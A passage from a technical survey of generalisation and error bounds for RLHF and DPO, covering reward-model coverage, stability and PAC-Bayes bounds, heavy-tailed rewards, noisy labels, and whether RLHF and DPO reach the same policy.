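Fluri and colleagues show that regularisation doesn't rule this out. If the harmful response has probability $p$ under the reference policy, the reward model must overrate it by an amount that grows like $\beta\log(1/p)$ for it to dominate the regularised policy. This adds about $p$ times that amount to the average error, and the product goes to zero as $p$ does. With $p$ at one in a million and $\beta = 0.1$, an estimated reward of 2.84 is enough for the trained policy to give the harmful response 99% of the time, and the average error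 is about three millionths. A dataset of 100,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy would have an 82% chance of not containing the response.

The bounds and the counterexamples differ in what they hold fixed. Zhu, Zhan, Zhao and their colleagues fix the data distribution, and therefore the coverage coefficient, then let the reward error shrink. Fluri and colleagues fix the error, then choose a distribution with coverage so poor that regret can still be high. They also prove that a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret when the data give every possible behaviour some probability. How small the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest behaviour.

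In the one-in-a-million case, $D^2$ is on the order of a million, so Zhao and colleagues' first round would need on the order of a hundred million labels, before counting the factors for the reward range and the size of the class. About 200 of those pairs would contain the harmful response, and a reward model fitted to them would be unlikely to keep overrating it by 2.84. Fluri and colleagues' result also allows the reward model to be wrong about one response without being wrong about any other. A linear reward with few features makes such an isolated error harder, because raising the reward of one response also raises that of others with the same features. This helps only if the features are adequate and the true reward is linear in them, which is not guaranteed for a language model.

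Pessimism would also help, since the harmful response would carry a large penalty until annotators had judged it. The policies that fail in Fluri and colleagues' analysis and the greedy policy that fails in Zhu and colleagues' construction are both chosen using the estimated reward with no penalty for uncertainty.

A developer who tests a reward model on held-out pairs from the training distribution learns about its average error but little about coverage. If the reward is linear in fixed features, the developer can compute the coverage term for any proposed policy from the features alone. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to build a valid confidence bound when the features change during fine-tuning.

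## Error bounds for the policy that training produces

Bounds that start from an estimated reward usually treat the policy as the exact optimum for that estimate. Real training makes a limited number of updates on a limited set of prompts, so it may not reach that optimum. Several papers since 2024 bound the error of the trained policy instead. They count different things as data, so their rates can't be compared directly.

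### Stability when the true reward is known

Li and colleagues use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example. Suppose we replace one of the $m$ training prompts and train again. If the objective changes by at most $\mathcal{E}$ on every possible prompt, the generalisation gap is, with high probability, at most of order $\mathcal{E}\log m + 1/\sqrt m$.

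The paper assumes the true reward is known, so its sample size $m$ is the number of prompts, and its $m^{-1/2}$ rate can't be used to estimate how many labels a developer needs. It also treats the objective on each training prompt as an exact average over all responses.

The reward is linear in the features, $\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, and the policy with weights $\theta$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}$ and normalises. (Li and colleagues absorb $\beta$ into the reward.) The optimal policy is the one with $\theta=\theta^*$. Because the reward is exact, $\theta^*$ is the best choice for every prompt separately, and so for every possible training set. No training prompt can pull the policy away from the right answer, as a wrong label could. The gradient of the training objective shows what can still go wrong:

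$$\nabla J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta).$$

Here $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features of the policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero when the remaining error lies entirely in directions along which those features do not vary.

If every eigenvalue of the expected covariance is at least some fixed $\sigma>0$ for all $\theta$, then on the order of $d_R/\sigma^2$ prompts (up to logarithms) are enough to recover $\theta^*$ exactly with high probability. With noisy labels, the error only shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues consider the eigenvalue condition unrealistic because real prompts usually vary in fewer directions. They replace it with feature coverage, which requires the feature vector of every response to every prompt to lie within order $1/m$ of the space that $V_S$ spans. Under this assumption, both the generalisation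 gap and the suboptimality are of order $m^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms.

Feature coverage is still a strong condition, because it has to hold for every prompt. Suppose one feature varies only among the responses to one prompt in a million. A set of 10,000 training prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and until one is included, the uncovered part of the feature vector doesn't shrink. Once one is included, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $V_S$ is of order $1/m$, so the constant in the bound grows at least in proportion to $m$, which cancels the gain from more prompts.

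Li and colleagues describe the bound as dimension-free because $d_R$ does not appear in it, but the bound can still depend on the dimension through the eigenvalues of $V_S$. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, these eigenvalues add up to at most $L^2$. When the training prompts cover $k$ directions, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at most $L^2/k$, so the constant is at least proportional to $k$. The paper also assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which allows at most $d_R$ responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token responses, so $d_R$ would have to be at least that large.

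For a policy trained by $T$ steps of gradient ascent, the bound becomes $T^{-1/4}+m^{-1/2}$. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step, it is $T^{-1/8}+m^{-1/2}$. The two terms are equal after $m^2$ steps of gradient ascent or $m^4$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. With $m=10{,}000$ prompts, that is $10^8$ passes through the whole set or $10^{16}$ single-prompt updates. These are upper bounds, and training may converge much faster. In Li and colleagues' simulations, with 24 and 32 dimensions, the suboptimality followed the $m^{-1/2}$ rate and fell with more steps.

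Here stability improves as training continues, whereas standard analyses of non-convex training predict that it gets worse. It improves because longer training brings the policies from any two training sets closer to the same optimum. This depends on the reward being correct, since longer training on a learned reward can lead to over-optimisation.

### Sampling error, reward shift and clipping

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He allow for a learned reward. They compare a fixed policy's measured objective with its true one. The measured objective uses $m$ prompts with $K$ responses each, scores from a reward model $\hat r$, and a KL penalty estimated from each response's log ratio $\ell=\log\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Developers often clip this log ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ because a few extreme values can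 destabilise training. The true objective uses $r^*$ and the exact KL divergence. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the two objectives is at most

$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}}_{\text{reward shift error}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big]}_{\text{KL clipping error}}.$$

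The bound on the sampling error follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent bounded quantities. Here each quantity is a response's reward minus $\beta$ times its clipped log ratio, and this difference lies in an interval of length $1+2\beta\tau$. The clipping error is $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes, and it doesn't shrink with more data.

The reward shift error limits how wrong the reward model can be, on average, about the policy's responses. $D$ is the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained, and $D_\pi$ is the distribution that the policy produces. Tang and colleagues rewrite the average over $D_\pi$ as a weighted average over $D$ and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The result is the root-mean-square reward error on $D$ times the coverage coefficient

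$$C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$ and $\tau=10$, the interval has length 2. For 10,000 prompts, 4 responses to each and 95% confidence, the sampling error is $2\times(0.0148+0.0074)\approx0.044$. If 1% of the log ratios exceed the clipping threshold, by 5 on average, the clipping error is 0.0025. But a coverage coefficient of 5 and a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 give a reward shift term of 0.5, half the range of the reward. Ten times as many prompts would cut the sampling error to 0.014 and leave the total above 0.5.

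For example, the coefficient is 5 for a policy that produces only responses from a particular 4% of $D$, each 25 times as often as in $D$. If the reward model overrates those responses by 0.5 and is right about everything else, its root-mean-square error on $D$ is $\sqrt{0.04\times0.25}=0.1$, but its average error on the policy's responses is 0.5, five times as large. The worst case in the bound can therefore occur, and optimising against $\hat r$ makes it more likely.

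The coefficient also grows fast, since it is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of $D_\pi$ from $D$. With a reward error of 0.1, the reward shift term passes 1 once this divergence exceeds about 4.6, which makes the bound useless for a reward between 0 and 1. A divergence of 4.6 averages only 0.023 per token over a 200-token response.

A developer also cannot compute the reward error from preference labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Labels do not determine the level of the reward, so $\hat r$ could be exactly 0.1 above $r^*$ everywhere and lead to the same policy as $r^*$. With a coefficient of 5, the reward shift term would still be 0.5. The theorem does not include the number of labels $n$. Maximum-likelihood bounds do, but they control errors in reward differences.

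The theorem bounds the generalisation gap, not the suboptimality. The bound is smallest for the untrained model if the reward model was trained on responses that the reference policy generated for the same distribution of prompts.

Tang and colleagues also use the formula to recommend how many responses to generate per prompt for a given compute budget. If every response takes the same compute, one response per prompt is best. Spending the 40,000 responses in the example on 40,000 prompts lowers the sampling error from 0.044 to 0.030. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best. This advice is for measuring a policy; GRPO needs at least two responses per prompt to train one.

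### Heavy-tailed scores

Reward models often produce scores with no fixed upper limit. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study scores whose probability of exceeding $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^s}$. Smaller values of $s$ mean heavier tails, and below $s=1$ a bound on the KL divergence no longer bounds the average score.

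For instance, let $s=1/2$. Under the reference policy, scores above 10,000 have probability $e^{-100}$. A policy that moves 0.1% of its probability to such responses raises its average score by about 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.09. Scores above a million have probability $e^{-1000}$, and moving 0.01% of the probability there raises the average by about 100, at a divergence of about 0.10. Moving probability to even rarer responses can make the gain as large as we like. Individual long responses normally have probabilities this small, since 200 tokens with a probability of 0.7% each give about $e^{-1000}$.

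Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily. They prove that the average score can rise by at most order $(D_\alpha+c)^{1/s}$, where $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $s$. In the first example the KL divergence is 0.09 but $D_2$ is about 86.

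This divergence is closely related to Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, which is the square root of the average of $e^{D_2}$ over prompts when the reward model's training data come from the reference policy on the same prompts. The coefficient is about $5\times10^{18}$ in the example, so a small KL divergence does not ensure good coverage even if the scores are bounded. It is much smaller for best-of-$K$ sampling, which draws $K$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. There, $D_2$ is at most $\log\big(K^2/(2K-1)\big)$, so the coefficient is at most about 5 for $K=50$.

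The theorem limits how far the learned score can rise, but a policy with a modest score may still have a low true reward. The constants are also large. In a test problem with $s=1/2$, the true bias from choosing an option after seeing the data is between 0.009 and 0.18. Zhang and colleagues bound this bias at about 71, compared with 832 for a classical method. They note that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they artificially make the tails heavier in one set of experiments.

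### From a fixed policy to a trained one

Tang and colleagues' bound above applies to a policy chosen without using the $m$ prompts. Training selects a policy for its performance on these prompts, which biases the measured value upwards. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this bias. Before seeing the prompts, the analyst fixes a prior distribution $P$ over policies. Training then gives a distribution $Q$, and the term $\log(4/\delta)$ in the sampling error becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(8/\delta)$. The other two errors become averages over $Q$.

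If a developer uses the prompts only to choose among 20 saved checkpoints, a uniform prior gives a KL term of $\log 20\approx3$, and the sampling error in the example rises from 0.044 to 0.060. This applies only to selection on held-out prompts, because the checkpoints must not depend on the prompts used to choose among them. A policy trained on the prompts themselves needs a prior over every policy that training might have produced. To keep the sampling error below 0.5 in the example, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ has to stay below about 550 nats (some 800 bits), whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters.

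In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang get around this by making the trained update very short to describe. Their prior gives more probability to shorter descriptions. If an update takes $b$ bits and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

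$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2+2\log b+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

To handle random text generation, the analysis rewrites each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the update and noise drawn independently of the update.

The mathematics dataset has 456,285 questions. With 64 responses per question and 95% confidence, the penalty in the bound would be about 0.07 for an update of 5,000 bits. For a standard adapter with ten million 16-bit parameters, it would be more than 12, which makes the bound uninformative because accuracy cannot exceed 1. The method therefore trains a large adapter by reinforcement learning, trains a tiny one to imitate it, and then rounds the tiny one's parameters to five possible values. The compressed models keep 84–97% of the original's performance.

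For a model with four billion parameters, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the untrained model's accuracy by 9–51% and lies within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy. The results cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, but the guarantee applies only to new prompts from the training distribution.

These guarantees are possible because a program scores every response correctly, which removes the reward shift error. Zhu, Alur and Kang's theorem would also hold for the scores of a bounded reward model, but it would guarantee only a high score from that model, and the 0.5 in the earlier example would remain. The theorem applies to any training method. If DPO and reinforcement learning produced updates of equal length and equal measured accuracy, both would have the same guarantee, so the theorem cannot explain why the two methods differ.

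### DPO after a limited number of updates

Offline DPO does not measure the quality of generated responses during training, so Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study how often DPO's implicit reward ranks a new pair of responses correctly. They analyse training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which is closer to practice than assuming a perfect fit.

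Their main example uses Anthropic's persona dataset. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it, and the two responses are "Yes" and "No". Let $g(x)$ be the embedding of a prompt, meaning the vector that the network's last layer turns into token probabilities, and let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be vectors with a single 1 marking the preferred and rejected token. The margin $r_i$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one on training pair $i$. If training changes only the last layer, the margin $\tilde r$ on a new pair grows at a speed proportional to

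$$\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-r_i)\,\big\langle\tilde y_w-\tilde y_l,\;y_{w,i}-y_{l,i}\big\rangle\,\big\langle g(\tilde x),\,g(x_i)\big\rangle.$$

Each training pair raises the margin on a new prompt if the two prompts have the same correct answer and lowers it if they have opposite ones. The effect is stronger when the prompts have similar embeddings and when the policy hasn't yet learned the training pair.

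Suppose one training statement has the answer "Yes" and a similarity of 0.9 to the new statement, and another has the answer "No" and a similarity of 0.2. The correct answer for the new statement is "Yes". At the start both training margins are zero, and the new statement's margin grows at a rate of $0.35\beta^2$. If the annotator mislabels the first statement, the rate becomes $-0.55\beta^2$ and the policy learns the wrong answer.

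Im and Li give conditions under which every training pair reaches a positive margin within finitely many steps and the model ranks new pairs correctly with high probability. The conditions depend on how many distinct concepts the data contain and how similar the responses are in structure. More examples per concept shorten the training needed to reach a given error.

Their later work deals with wrong labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, start from data in which every prompt has one correct answer and flip each label with probability $q$. They assume that the embeddings lie on a sphere and cluster around one mean direction for "Yes" prompts and another for "No" prompts. Both clusters follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a normal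 distribution. Write $d$ for the length of the embedding vector and $\kappa$ for how tightly each cluster is concentrated, normalised as $k=2\kappa/d$. If the mean directions are far enough apart and training is short enough, then with high probability

$$\text{error rate}\le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,k^2}{5(2+k)}\right)\quad\text{whenever}\quad q\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right).$$

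Flipping a share $q$ of the labels multiplies the average push in the right direction by $1-2q$, but the random error in that average still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The number of labels must therefore grow at least as fast as $1/\big(k^2(1-2q)^2\big)$, up to logarithms. Going from 10% to 40% flipped labels multiplies this quantity by 16. The error bound is very sensitive to concentration. With $d=512$, its exponential factor is about $10^{-15}$ for $k=1$ and 0.47 for $k=1/8$. The result also covers related losses, and Im and Li prove a similar one for labels that are noisier when the two answers are close.

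They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two persona behaviours, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the behaviour whose "Yes" and "No" embeddings were further apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the classes more widely and was more robust, while a smaller model was less robust.

The evidence for the clustering assumption is mixed. Embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated within each class, with nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their class mean. But for the two behaviours, the class means were only 5 and 18 units apart, while the embeddings were about 140 units long. If both measurements use the same scaling, the angles between the means are roughly 2 and 8 degrees, whereas the theorem requires a "sufficiently large" angle.

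The error rate in both papers also does not fully measure the quality of a policy's answers. A pair counts as correct if training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses start with log-probabilities of −40 and −35, and training moves them to −39 and −35.5. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, even though the rejected response is still about 33 times as likely as the preferred one. In the noisy-label analysis, every new prompt has the same two possible responses as the training prompts. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where DPO moves probability to responses that appear in no labelled pair.

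The table sets these results beside the pessimistic reward-estimation bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao.

| Result | What counts as a sample | Main assumptions | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Jordan and Jiao | $n$ preference labels | Linear true reward; Bradley-Terry labels; data cover the best policy | Suboptimality |
| Li and colleagues | $m$ prompts | True reward known and linear; feature coverage | Generalisation gap and suboptimality |
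| Tang and colleagues | $m$ prompts, $K$ responses each | Rewards in [0,1]; finite coverage coefficient; reward error taken as given | Generalisation gap |
| Zhang and colleagues, Rényi bound | None; works with exact distributions | Limited tails of the score; limited Rényi divergence | Rise in the average learned score |
| Zhu, Alur and Kang | $m$ prompts, $K$ responses each | Reward checked by a program; short description of the update; same prompt distribution | True expected reward, from below |
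| Im and Li, clean labels | $n$ preference labels | Few or well-separated concepts; limited training | Share of new pairs ranked wrongly |
| Im and Li, noisy labels | $n$ preference labels | Two separated clusters of embeddings; random label flips; limited training | Share of new pairs ranked wrongly |

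## The view that both routes reach the same policy

DPO is appealing partly because of the claim that it does the same job as RLHF with fewer components. The strongest form of this claim is a theorem that RLHF and DPO return the same policy given unlimited preference labels, models flexible enough to fit them and exact optimisation. If the two methods return different policies, at least one of these conditions must not hold.

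### What the equivalence requires

Both methods must use the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. The proof also needs these conditions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, so no response is certain to win a comparison.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- For each prompt, a chain of compared pairs leads from any response to any other.
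- The reward class contains the true reward, up to a function of the prompt, and the policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$.
- The number of labels is unlimited, and training finds the exact optimum of each objective.

Take one pair of responses, and let $u$ be the difference in reward that a model assigns to them. With unlimited labels, the average loss on this pair is

$$-p^*\log\sigma(u)-(1-p^*)\log\sigma(-u),$$

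where $p^*$ is the true probability that the first response wins. The derivative of this loss is $\sigma(u)-p^*$, which is zero only where $\sigma(u)=p^*$. Because labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that point is the true reward difference, and it is finite because $p^*$ is neither 0 nor 1.

In RLHF, realisability means that some reward in the class reaches this minimum on every compared pair. Exact optimisation finds such a reward, and adding up differences along the chains shows that it gives the correct difference between any two responses, even if they were never compared. The learned reward therefore equals $r^*$ plus a function of the prompt. That function shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the reinforcement learning stage maximises the true objective and returns $\pi^*$.

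In DPO, the implicit reward is well defined because the reference probabilities are positive. The implicit reward of $\pi^*$ has the true reward differences, so $\pi^*$ minimises the loss if the policy class contains it. Any other minimiser must have the same implicit reward difference as $\pi^*$ on every compared pair, and hence, through the chains of compared pairs, between any two responses. It therefore has the same probability ratios as $\pi^*$, and because each policy's probabilities add up to one, the two policies are identical.

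Shi and colleagues prove the theorem for pairs sampled from the reference policy, so that every response is compared with every other. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, neither loss determines the probability of the first group relative to the second. That relative probability then depends on details of the model and the training procedure, and may differ between the two methods.

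### A finite number of labels

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two methods on a fixed dataset. They assume a linear reward with $d_R$ features and values between 0 and 1. The policy is log-linear, which means that its log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features up to normalisation, and these features can express everything that the reward features can. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on suboptimality are

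$$\text{RLHF: }\ \beta D+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta D+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy with the highest true reward. The shared term $\beta D$ is a bias, because the KL penalty can lower the policy's reward even when the true reward is known.

The second terms differ because the proofs use different measures of error. For RLHF, the loss is at most proportional to the error in the estimated reward, which is about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. For DPO, an error of $\epsilon$ in the implicit reward is an error of $\epsilon/\beta$ in the policy's weights, and the loss is about $\beta$ times the square of that, or $\epsilon^2/\beta$. Since $\epsilon^2$ is about $d_P/n$, the loss is about $d_P/(\beta n)$.

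With $d_R=d_P=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ labels, the RLHF term is 0.1. The DPO term is also 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is 1, the full range of the reward. With a million labels and $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF term falls to 0.01 and the DPO term to 0.001. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with few labels and DPO with many, provided that the biases are similar.

A developer using DPO can choose $\beta$ to balance the two terms. They are equal at $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/(nD)}$, where the total is $2\sqrt{d_PD/n}$. If $D=1$, the best $\beta$ in the example is 0.1 and the total is 0.2. The RLHF bound has no $\beta$ in its second term, so Nika and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to zero there, which removes the bias and leaves 0.1. But $D$ can be much larger than 1 for a language model. If the best response has a log-probability of −40 under the reference policy, $D$ is 40 and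 the DPO total is at least 1.26, so the bound guarantees nothing. (The actual bias may be much smaller if many other responses are nearly as good.)

Setting $\beta$ to zero in RLHF also causes problems that the formula doesn't show. The weights of the optimal policy grow in proportion to $1/\beta$, but the policy class limits their length, so for small enough $\beta$ the class no longer contains the optimum. Without a penalty the policy is also greedy, and the greedy policy chose the invented citation in the earlier example of thinly sampled features.

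The bounds account for such cases through constants that the short formulas omit. For RLHF, one constant is a coverage number, which is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so with 100 features this number is at least 5. Another constant reflects the flatness of the logistic curve and is about 9.5 if the reward weights have length at most 1. Together they raise the 0.1 to at least 4.8. For DPO, the proof multiplies the error by the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, which is at least 25, so its 0.1 becomes at least 2.5. (The theorem has the square root of this factor, which doesn't match the proof.) Further factors grow exponentially with the size of the policy's weights. The formulas are useful for comparing rates, but they don't predict how much reward either method would lose.

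Comparing rates can mislead even when $d_R=d_P$. Suppose the reward and the policy use the same features, and let $z$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses. The reward model predicts the label from $\langle\omega,z\rangle$, and DPO predicts it from $\beta\langle\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}},z\rangle$, where $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the trained and reference policies. Substituting $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ turns one loss into the other. If the data determine the weights and the limits on their norm don't bind, the exact reinforcement learning stage then produces the same policy as DPO. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods have the same sample complexity in this case.

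So at $\beta=0.01$, the error terms 0.1 and 1 are for the same policy, and they differ because of the proofs. Zhao and colleagues' faster rate for the KL-regularised objective already gives the smaller error term for a policy built from an estimated reward. The advantage that Nika and colleagues find for DPO with many labels is therefore no reason to prefer DPO to RLHF.

A difference in dimension matters more. With $d_R=100$, $d_P=10{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the RLHF term is still 0.1, but if $D=1$, no choice of $\beta$ brings the DPO total below 2. Nika and colleagues expect such differences in sequential problems, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. This may or may not apply to language models.

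Nika and colleagues also analyse training that stops early. Leaving out constants, each step of gradient descent multiplies their bound on the reward model's squared error by $1-1/n$, and their bound for DPO by $1-\beta/n$. With $n=10{,}000$ labels and $\beta=0.1$, the reward model's bound takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value, and DPO's takes about 100,000. These are worst-case bounds for training on the full dataset at every step, and actual training may be much faster.

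The comparison also depends on how performance is measured. Nika and colleagues measure true reward without the KL penalty, although both methods maximise the penalised objective. This lets them tune $\beta$ separately for each method, but RLHF with $\beta=0$ has a different target from DPO with $\beta=0.1$. Shi and colleagues prefer to measure the penalised objective because both methods share it and it removes the bias term. Changing $\beta$ then changes the objective itself. Leaving out the penalty makes sense if a developer uses it only to protect against errors in the reward, but including it makes sense if they value closeness to the reference in itself, perhaps to preserve variety or fluency.

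### When one response nearly always wins

The equivalence theorem requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. As a probability approaches 1, the reward difference needed to produce it goes to infinity, and the KL penalty constrains the policy less and less. If one of two responses is always preferred, the optimal DPO policy gives the other a probability of zero, however large $\beta$ is.

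Azar, Rowland, Piot and colleagues raised this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative. According to Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average probability of beating a response from the reference policy. This reward can never exceed 1. The corresponding loss on a labelled pair is

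$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

When the same response in a pair always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference between the two responses' log-ratios grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at a difference of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. If the first response wins with probability $p$, and the two are the only possible responses and have equal reference probabilities, the IPO loss is lowest at a difference of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table gives the optimal differences at $\beta=0.1$.

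| Probability that the better response wins | Bradley-Terry reward difference | Log-ratio difference under DPO | Log-ratio difference under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 69 | 5.0 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 5.0 |

IPO therefore restores the penalty's influence by changing the objective, and its optimum differs from RLHF's even when preferences are far from certain.

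Near-certain preferences alone do not make RLHF and DPO reach different policies. A reward model without limits on its scores fits the same labels with the same infinite difference, and the policy trained on it also drives the losing response's probability to zero. In practice, a developer may stop training the reward model early or restrict its scores. If either measure keeps the reward difference at 3, the policy's log-ratio difference is 30 at $\beta=0.1$. DPO stopped at an implicit reward difference of 3 gives the same 30. The equivalence theorem assumes exact optimisation, so it does not address which procedure stops sooner in practice.

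Small datasets make moderate preferences look certain. If the better response wins 73% of the time and each pair has three labels, all three labels agree on about 41% of pairs. With one label per pair, as in the earlier example of the two summaries, every pair looks certain unless labels on similar pairs disagree.

Hu and colleagues prove another limitation of DPO and IPO. Their ideal policy reflects people's preferences in proportion, and so keeps some variety. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions about the data, minimising any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. RLHF has the same limitation, since its optimum leaves the reference policy unchanged only where all responses have equal reward. The objection therefore applies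 to the goal that RLHF and DPO share.

### Does the RLHF optimum minimise the DPO loss?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs one more condition. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ for a policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and $\Delta r^*$ for the true reward difference. The RLHF optimum satisfies

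$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ can be negative, so the optimal policy still makes the worse response more likely than the better one. Yang and colleagues claim that the two methods have the same objective if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every labelled pair.

The standard derivation doesn't support this claim. Suppose the reference log-odds of the better response over the worse one are −5, the reward difference is 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$. The RLHF optimum has log-odds of $-5+2=-3$, so the worse response is still about 20 times as likely as the better one. Annotators choose the better response with probability $\sigma(0.2)\approx0.55$. The average DPO loss over their labels is lowest where the implicit reward difference is 0.2, regardless of the sign of the log-odds,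 and here that is also at log-odds of −3.

Yang and colleagues' proof wrongly counts the preferred response as the winner every time. To show that $\pi^*$ does not minimise the DPO loss when the condition fails, they compare it with a policy that makes the preferred response slightly more likely, and find that this policy has a lower loss. If they had included the 45% of labels that favour the other response, they would have found that a small change in either direction from $\pi^*$ raises the loss. Their calculation also never uses the failed condition, so it would equally show that $\pi^*$ does not minimise the loss when $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, whose proof relies on labels going both ways.

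In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. Their argument then relies on the DPO loss pushing the log-odds up without limit. This happens when every label on a pair agrees, but it is the problem of near-certain preferences again, and it arises whether the reference policy is good or bad.

The paper does point out that a policy can be optimal under the shared objective and still favour many of the responses that annotators rejected, which is a real weakness of that objective. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues find $\delta_{\pi^*}\le0$ on 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average correction $\Delta r^*/\beta$ was 0.20. But that correction implies an average reward difference of 0.02, at which Bradley-Terry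 annotators would pick the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the rewards may not be on the Bradley-Terry scale. Length also complicates the interpretation. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so the preferred response can have negative log-odds simply because it is longer.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to make the log-odds positive. The gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\hat r_w+\hat r_l)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. For a pair with reference log-odds of −47, this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.009 by the time the log-odds reach zero. This is an obstacle for a developer who wants the preferred response to be the more likely one. It doesn't mean DPO fails to reach the RLHF optimum, where the log-odds are only 0.2 higher than at the start if the reward difference is average.

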